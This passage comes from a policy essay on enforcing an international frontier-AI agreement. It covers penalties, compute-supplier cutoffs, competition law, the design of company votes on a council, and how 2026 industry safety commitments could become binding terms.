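Resident evaluators are a milder penalty, and they also raise the chance of detecting the next breach. Bank supervisors already work inside large banks, and American prosecutors have sometimes required a company to accept an outside monitor for several years to avoid a trial. After a first serious breach, a council could require the developer to host and pay for evaluators for three years. If every developer already had resident evaluators, the penalty would have to give those evaluators more power, such as the right to stop a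 run for 48 hours.

American constitutional law limits some of these powers. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. They regard an order against releasing a model openly as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts seldom allow. An order to stop using chips looks easier to defend than an order to stop publishing. The United States should test this in its implementing law before the first case arises.

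### Contracts with companies

The agreement could also bind a developer by contract. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, signs contracts with companies that a member state sponsors. It can suspend or end a contract, but normally only for serious, persistent and wilful violations after warnings. An AI agreement would need to allow these penalties after a first violation, because a single forbidden training run may cause the harm the agreement is meant to prevent.

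The Seabed Authority also has a form of default approval, but it favours the companies. If the Authority's expert commission recommends an exploration plan, it goes ahead unless two thirds of the council's voting members, including a majority in each of its groups of states, reject it, normally within 60 days. Drafters who copy a default from one clause to another should check whom it helps. Penalties should take effect if the council does nothing, while a licence to train a larger model should require the council's approval.

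A company can also look for a more lenient government. In April 2025 The Metals Company, whose subsidiaries hold two of the Authority's exploration contracts, applied to the United States for permission to mine the international seabed. The United States has never joined the underlying treaty. A frontier developer would find this harder in the short run because it would have to move its researchers and find new data centres. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, doubts that the leading companies could move all their researchers out of California within months, though they could over several years.

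### Companies that refuse service

Chip makers and cloud providers can carry out a penalty faster than customs officers, and very few of them need to take part. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* notes that even ASML, the lithography monopolist, depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors. If Zeiss stopped deliveries, ASML could not easily find another supplier.

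Private companies have enforced international sanctions before. In March 2012, EU law required SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, to cut off sanctioned Iranian banks. SWIFT therefore did not have to decide for itself who deserved the penalty.

Without such an order, companies that act together risk breaking competition law. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, including bare agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal whatever the reasons, and judge others by weighing the benefits against the harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a promise by several laboratories to slow down could fall into the first group, where a safety argument would probably fail. A joint investment in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would carry less legal risk. An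 existing law on joint research gives only partial protection.

Companies that jointly refuse to supply a violator run a similar risk. In 1961 the US Supreme Court heard a complaint from Radiant Burners, a maker of gas heaters. An industry association had refused its heater a seal of approval, and gas companies would not supply gas for heaters without the seal. Radiant Burners said that the tests were arbitrary and that its competitors influenced them. The court let the case proceed. A small AI developer could make a similar complaint if suppliers denied it computing power because it lacked a safety certificate.

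Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett raised the same concern about competition law in 2023, when they described a scheme that Scholefield and colleagues include in their review. If one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, all the participating developers would pause similar work. They considered several ways to organise this, including public pressure, contracts, a shared auditor and a legal duty. A legal duty raises the fewest competition law problems because each company would be obeying the government rather than making an agreement with its rivals.

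American law already gives oil companies a narrow exemption from competition law. The International Energy Agency, founded after the 1973 oil crisis, relies on these companies to redirect supplies in an emergency. They have a defence against competition lawsuits for what they do under approved plans, subject to government monitoring. An AI agreement could require every party to pass a similar law, limited to penalties that the council has let through.

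The exemption would still leave suppliers tempted to hurt rivals. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and also develop models, so cutting off a competitor could win them its customers. They may also protect a violator they have a stake in. Amazon and Google have invested billions in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI. A supplier should therefore have no choice about whether to cut off a customer once a penalty takes effect, and very little before then. It might suspend an account on its own for up to 72 hours if it saw signs of a forbidden run, as long as it told the secretariat at once and paid damages if it had acted in bad faith.

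Long-term contracts also make it harder to cut off a developer's access to computing. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Spread evenly, the part it cannot cancel comes to about $41 billion a year. If a council cut off a developer with such contracts and they stayed in force, the developer would owe that sum for machines it could not use, and might go bankrupt. If the penalty cancelled the contracts, the suppliers would lose the money and have a reason to resist the penalty. The agreement should settle who pays before anyone knows which company will be penalized. For example, payments could continue for six months, which is enough time for a supplier to find new tenants while chips are scarce.

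### Four ways to give companies a voice

| Design | What companies can do in a penalty case | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | Give evidence if someone asks | Governments stay responsible | The council may misread technical facts |
| Advice only | Comment on every recommendation by a deadline | The council gets expertise quickly | Companies may flood it with objections |
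| Separate chamber | Vote among themselves | Their position is public | The chamber becomes a veto if its consent counts |
| Full votes | Vote alongside states | Companies may accept the result more readily | A few companies can decide close cases |

The International Labour Organization has the longest experience with full votes for members outside government. Each country sends four delegates to its annual conference, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Delegates vote as individuals, so an employer can vote against the government of the same country. If a government appoints only the employer or only the worker delegate, that person may speak but not vote, which stops governments from giving a vote only to the side they like. On the governing body, which handles enforcement, governments have 28 seats and employers and workers have 14 each.

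Delegates from outside government can accuse a state when other governments would rather not. In 1996, twenty-five worker delegates to the International Labour Organization filed the complaint that led to the measures against Myanmar. Letting AI companies file complaints might keep the procedure from going unused, as challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have, because a developer may notice that a rival abroad is buying far more chips than it declares. A developer may also make up such an accusation, so its complaint should only open an inquiry.

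The same organisation also shows how a business group can block enforcement with a minority of the votes. In 2012 the employers disputed whether one of its conventions protected the right to strike, and refused to agree on the list of countries whose conduct a conference committee would examine. The list required agreement between employers and workers, so the employers could block it without winning a vote. The committee examined no country's case that year, for the first time since the 1920s.

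Employers at the ILO also face workers with equal votes, but an AI council would have no obvious group to balance the companies. Civil society groups could fill that role, but someone would have to choose them, and some depend on industry money.

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, tied votes to investment. Each country chose a public or private body to invest in the system, and the United States chose Comsat, a private company that at first held about 61% of the shares. Under the permanent rules of 1973, each investor's use of the satellites determined its share, and its share determined its vote on the board. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other members divided any excess equally. A major decision needed the support of either four members with two thirds of the votes or all members but three, whatever their shares, so small investors could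 outvote Comsat only if nearly all of them agreed.

The 40% limit would help an AI council a little. In the earlier example with votes weighted by computing power, State A had 60% of the votes and its three allies had 28%. With State A excluded from the vote, capping its share at 40% would lower its allies' share of the remaining votes from 70% to 54%. The allies could no longer block a penalty if blocking required two thirds of the votes, but they still could if it required a simple majority. Intelsat was also running a business, so those who paid for a satellite had a fair claim to decide when to launch it, whereas an AI agreement has to restrain the companies that spend the most on frontier training.

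Intelsat also separated states from investors, with an assembly for governments and a meeting for investors. A separate chamber is harder to combine with default approval. If a majority in either chamber can block a penalty, the companies have a veto. If blocking requires a majority in both, the companies can force a penalty through by not objecting, even when every government opposes it. A company chamber would be safer for technical standards, such as how to count computing power, if states had the final word.

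### Three company seats on a council of fifteen

Suppose the council of fifteen states adds three seats for AI companies, each with one vote. The two-thirds majority needed to block a penalty then rises from ten objections to twelve. Nine governments, too few to block a penalty on their own even before the change, can now block one if all three companies also object. But if eleven governments object and the companies stay silent, the penalty takes effect, though eleven objections would have been enough before the companies joined.

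The next table keeps the earlier assumptions about how governments vote on justified and unjustified penalties. The companies always vote together.

| Rule and type of penalty | No company votes | Companies oppose it | Companies want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval by two thirds, justified | 15.1% | 1.8% | 30.4% |
| Default, two thirds to block, justified | 99.6% | 98.5% | Nearly 100% |
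| Default, two thirds to block, unjustified | 59.7% | 39.0% | 90.9% |
| Default, simple majority to block, justified | 95.0% | 86.9% | 99.6% |
| Default, simple majority to block, unjustified | 21.3% | 9.5% | 59.7% |
| Default, two thirds to block, justified, six governments always object | 73.0% | 46.3% | 97.5% |

Under ordinary approval, the main danger is that companies will protect a violator. Under default approval, they can seldom protect one alone, but they can make an unjustified penalty against a rival very likely to pass. Once the accused has six loyal allies, however, company objections push the chance that a justified penalty passes well below the 67% needed for deterrence in the earlier example.

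Recusal (barring a member with an interest in the case) solves this only if it is broad enough. If only the accused developer is recused, seventeen members remain, and a two-thirds majority still requires twelve votes. Two silent rivals would have the same effect as three, so an unjustified penalty would still pass 90.9% of the time. If all three companies are recused, the threshold returns to ten of the fifteen states and the figures in the first column apply.

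Almost every case would affect all three companies as competitors, suppliers or investors. A strict recusal rule would therefore exclude them from nearly every penalty vote, and drafters might as well give them no vote on penalties.

### Expertise, speed and capture

Companies know things that governments need. Their engineers can tell whether a jump in power use looks like training or ordinary customer traffic, and they are usually the first to hear of an escaped agent. An advisory panel of company engineers could give the secretariat an opinion within 24 hours. Giving the companies a vote as well would add little, and waiting for them to agree on a position might slow the case down.

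Companies can capture a regulator, so that it comes to serve them, without bribing anyone. In 1980, to keep plastic pipe for electrical wiring out of an influential fire safety code, American makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. The plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later upheld the plastic-pipe maker's right to damages. Compared with the steel-pipe industry, the AI industry is smaller and much richer, and it employs many of the people who understand frontier training.

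Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that a paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, similarly warns of "regulatory moats". These are rules that established companies can afford to follow but newcomers cannot. CDT's Miranda Bogen adds that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools.

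A compromise already exists in American finance, where the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by brokers, can fine them or bar them from the industry. Its board has more members from outside the industry than from within it, and the government can review its penalties. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in the summer of 2026, and Ramzanali and Lenhart write that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Such a body could handle cases of late reporting and weak security. But there are thousands of brokers and only a few frontier developers, who would find it much easier to bargain over each other's cases.

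### What companies had accepted by December 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to Holland & Knight, it proposed three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. Third, other governments would join under an inspection system. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported the call the same day, and OpenAI now backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators in frontier laboratories.

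Amodei acknowledged that the second step might need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". That gives governments something to bargain with.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Under the accord, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, frontier companies should have internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems get fixed. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it contains no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, so each company can choose its own.

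The wording is also weak. A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. They use "will" just once, in promising to meet regularly. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the event but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. So Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud providers, have not made even this promise, though an agreement would need their help to cut off a violator.

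Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, is more favorable. He calls the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it leaves questions open. The Accord got direct competitors to name the same four controls in public, which gives anyone drafting an agreement a list that those companies would find it hard to call unreasonable.

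On 30 November, Amodei went further in the second part of his essay, which set out five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, summarises them. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model. Government could block training and internal use as well as release, under a defined procedure, and would limit how fast AI systems could improve their successors. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The column objects that many of the likely auditors have financial or personal ties to Anthropic. Whether or not that is fair to any particular auditor, developers should not choose or pay their own auditors.

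It is also easier for a chief executive to support a rule publicly before it hurts the company's business. According to Hot Air, Anthropic had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its shareholders may view a long halt differently from its chief executive.

### Turning promises into binding terms

By early December none of this had become federal law. Tam's *United States* lists several bipartisan bills in Congress, some with mandatory audits and ways to shut down dangerous systems. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats after the midterm elections. If they all voted for a bill, they would still need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a presidential veto.

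U.S. states have moved faster. California already requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. California's governor has also recommended emergency shutdown orders and limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research run by AI. The legislature was due to return on 7 December.

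Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published on 18 November, argues that development and deployment can be constrained in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. The legal test for CFIUS's agreements with companies is similar, requiring them to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

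The Accord's four controls would need considerable rewriting to pass that test. Some of the time limits below come from ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an American policy blueprint under which developers would report quarterly on the automation of their research and within four business days on important changes.

| Accord | Binding version | First penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|
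| Internal controls | The developer shall run listed tests before and during training, and report a failed test within four business days | Halt until the tests are complete |
| Internal checking team | A named officer shall certify the controls every quarter | Bar on the officer for a knowingly false certificate |
| Outside auditor | The secretariat shall choose the auditor and pay from a common fund | Suspended training licence for refusing access |
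| Board committee | The committee shall have each reported fault corrected within 30 days | Resident evaluators with the power to stop a run |

Companies accept CFIUS's terms because they want it to approve their deals. An AI agreement would need to offer them something they want as much. Governments could reserve protection from competition law for developers that sign the binding version, or make signing a condition of buying large numbers of chips. They could also use public contracts. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests limiting federal contracts to models that follow one of several sets of principles chosen by a citizens' council, and expects few laboratories to give up that business.

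A developer that signs first takes on burdens that its rivals avoid, so each will wait for the others. To prevent this, the contracts could take effect only when, say, five of the six largest developers had signed. Cloud providers would then refuse large training runs to any developer that had not signed. Governments would have to impose this refusal themselves, because it could be an illegal boycott if the companies agreed to it among themselves.
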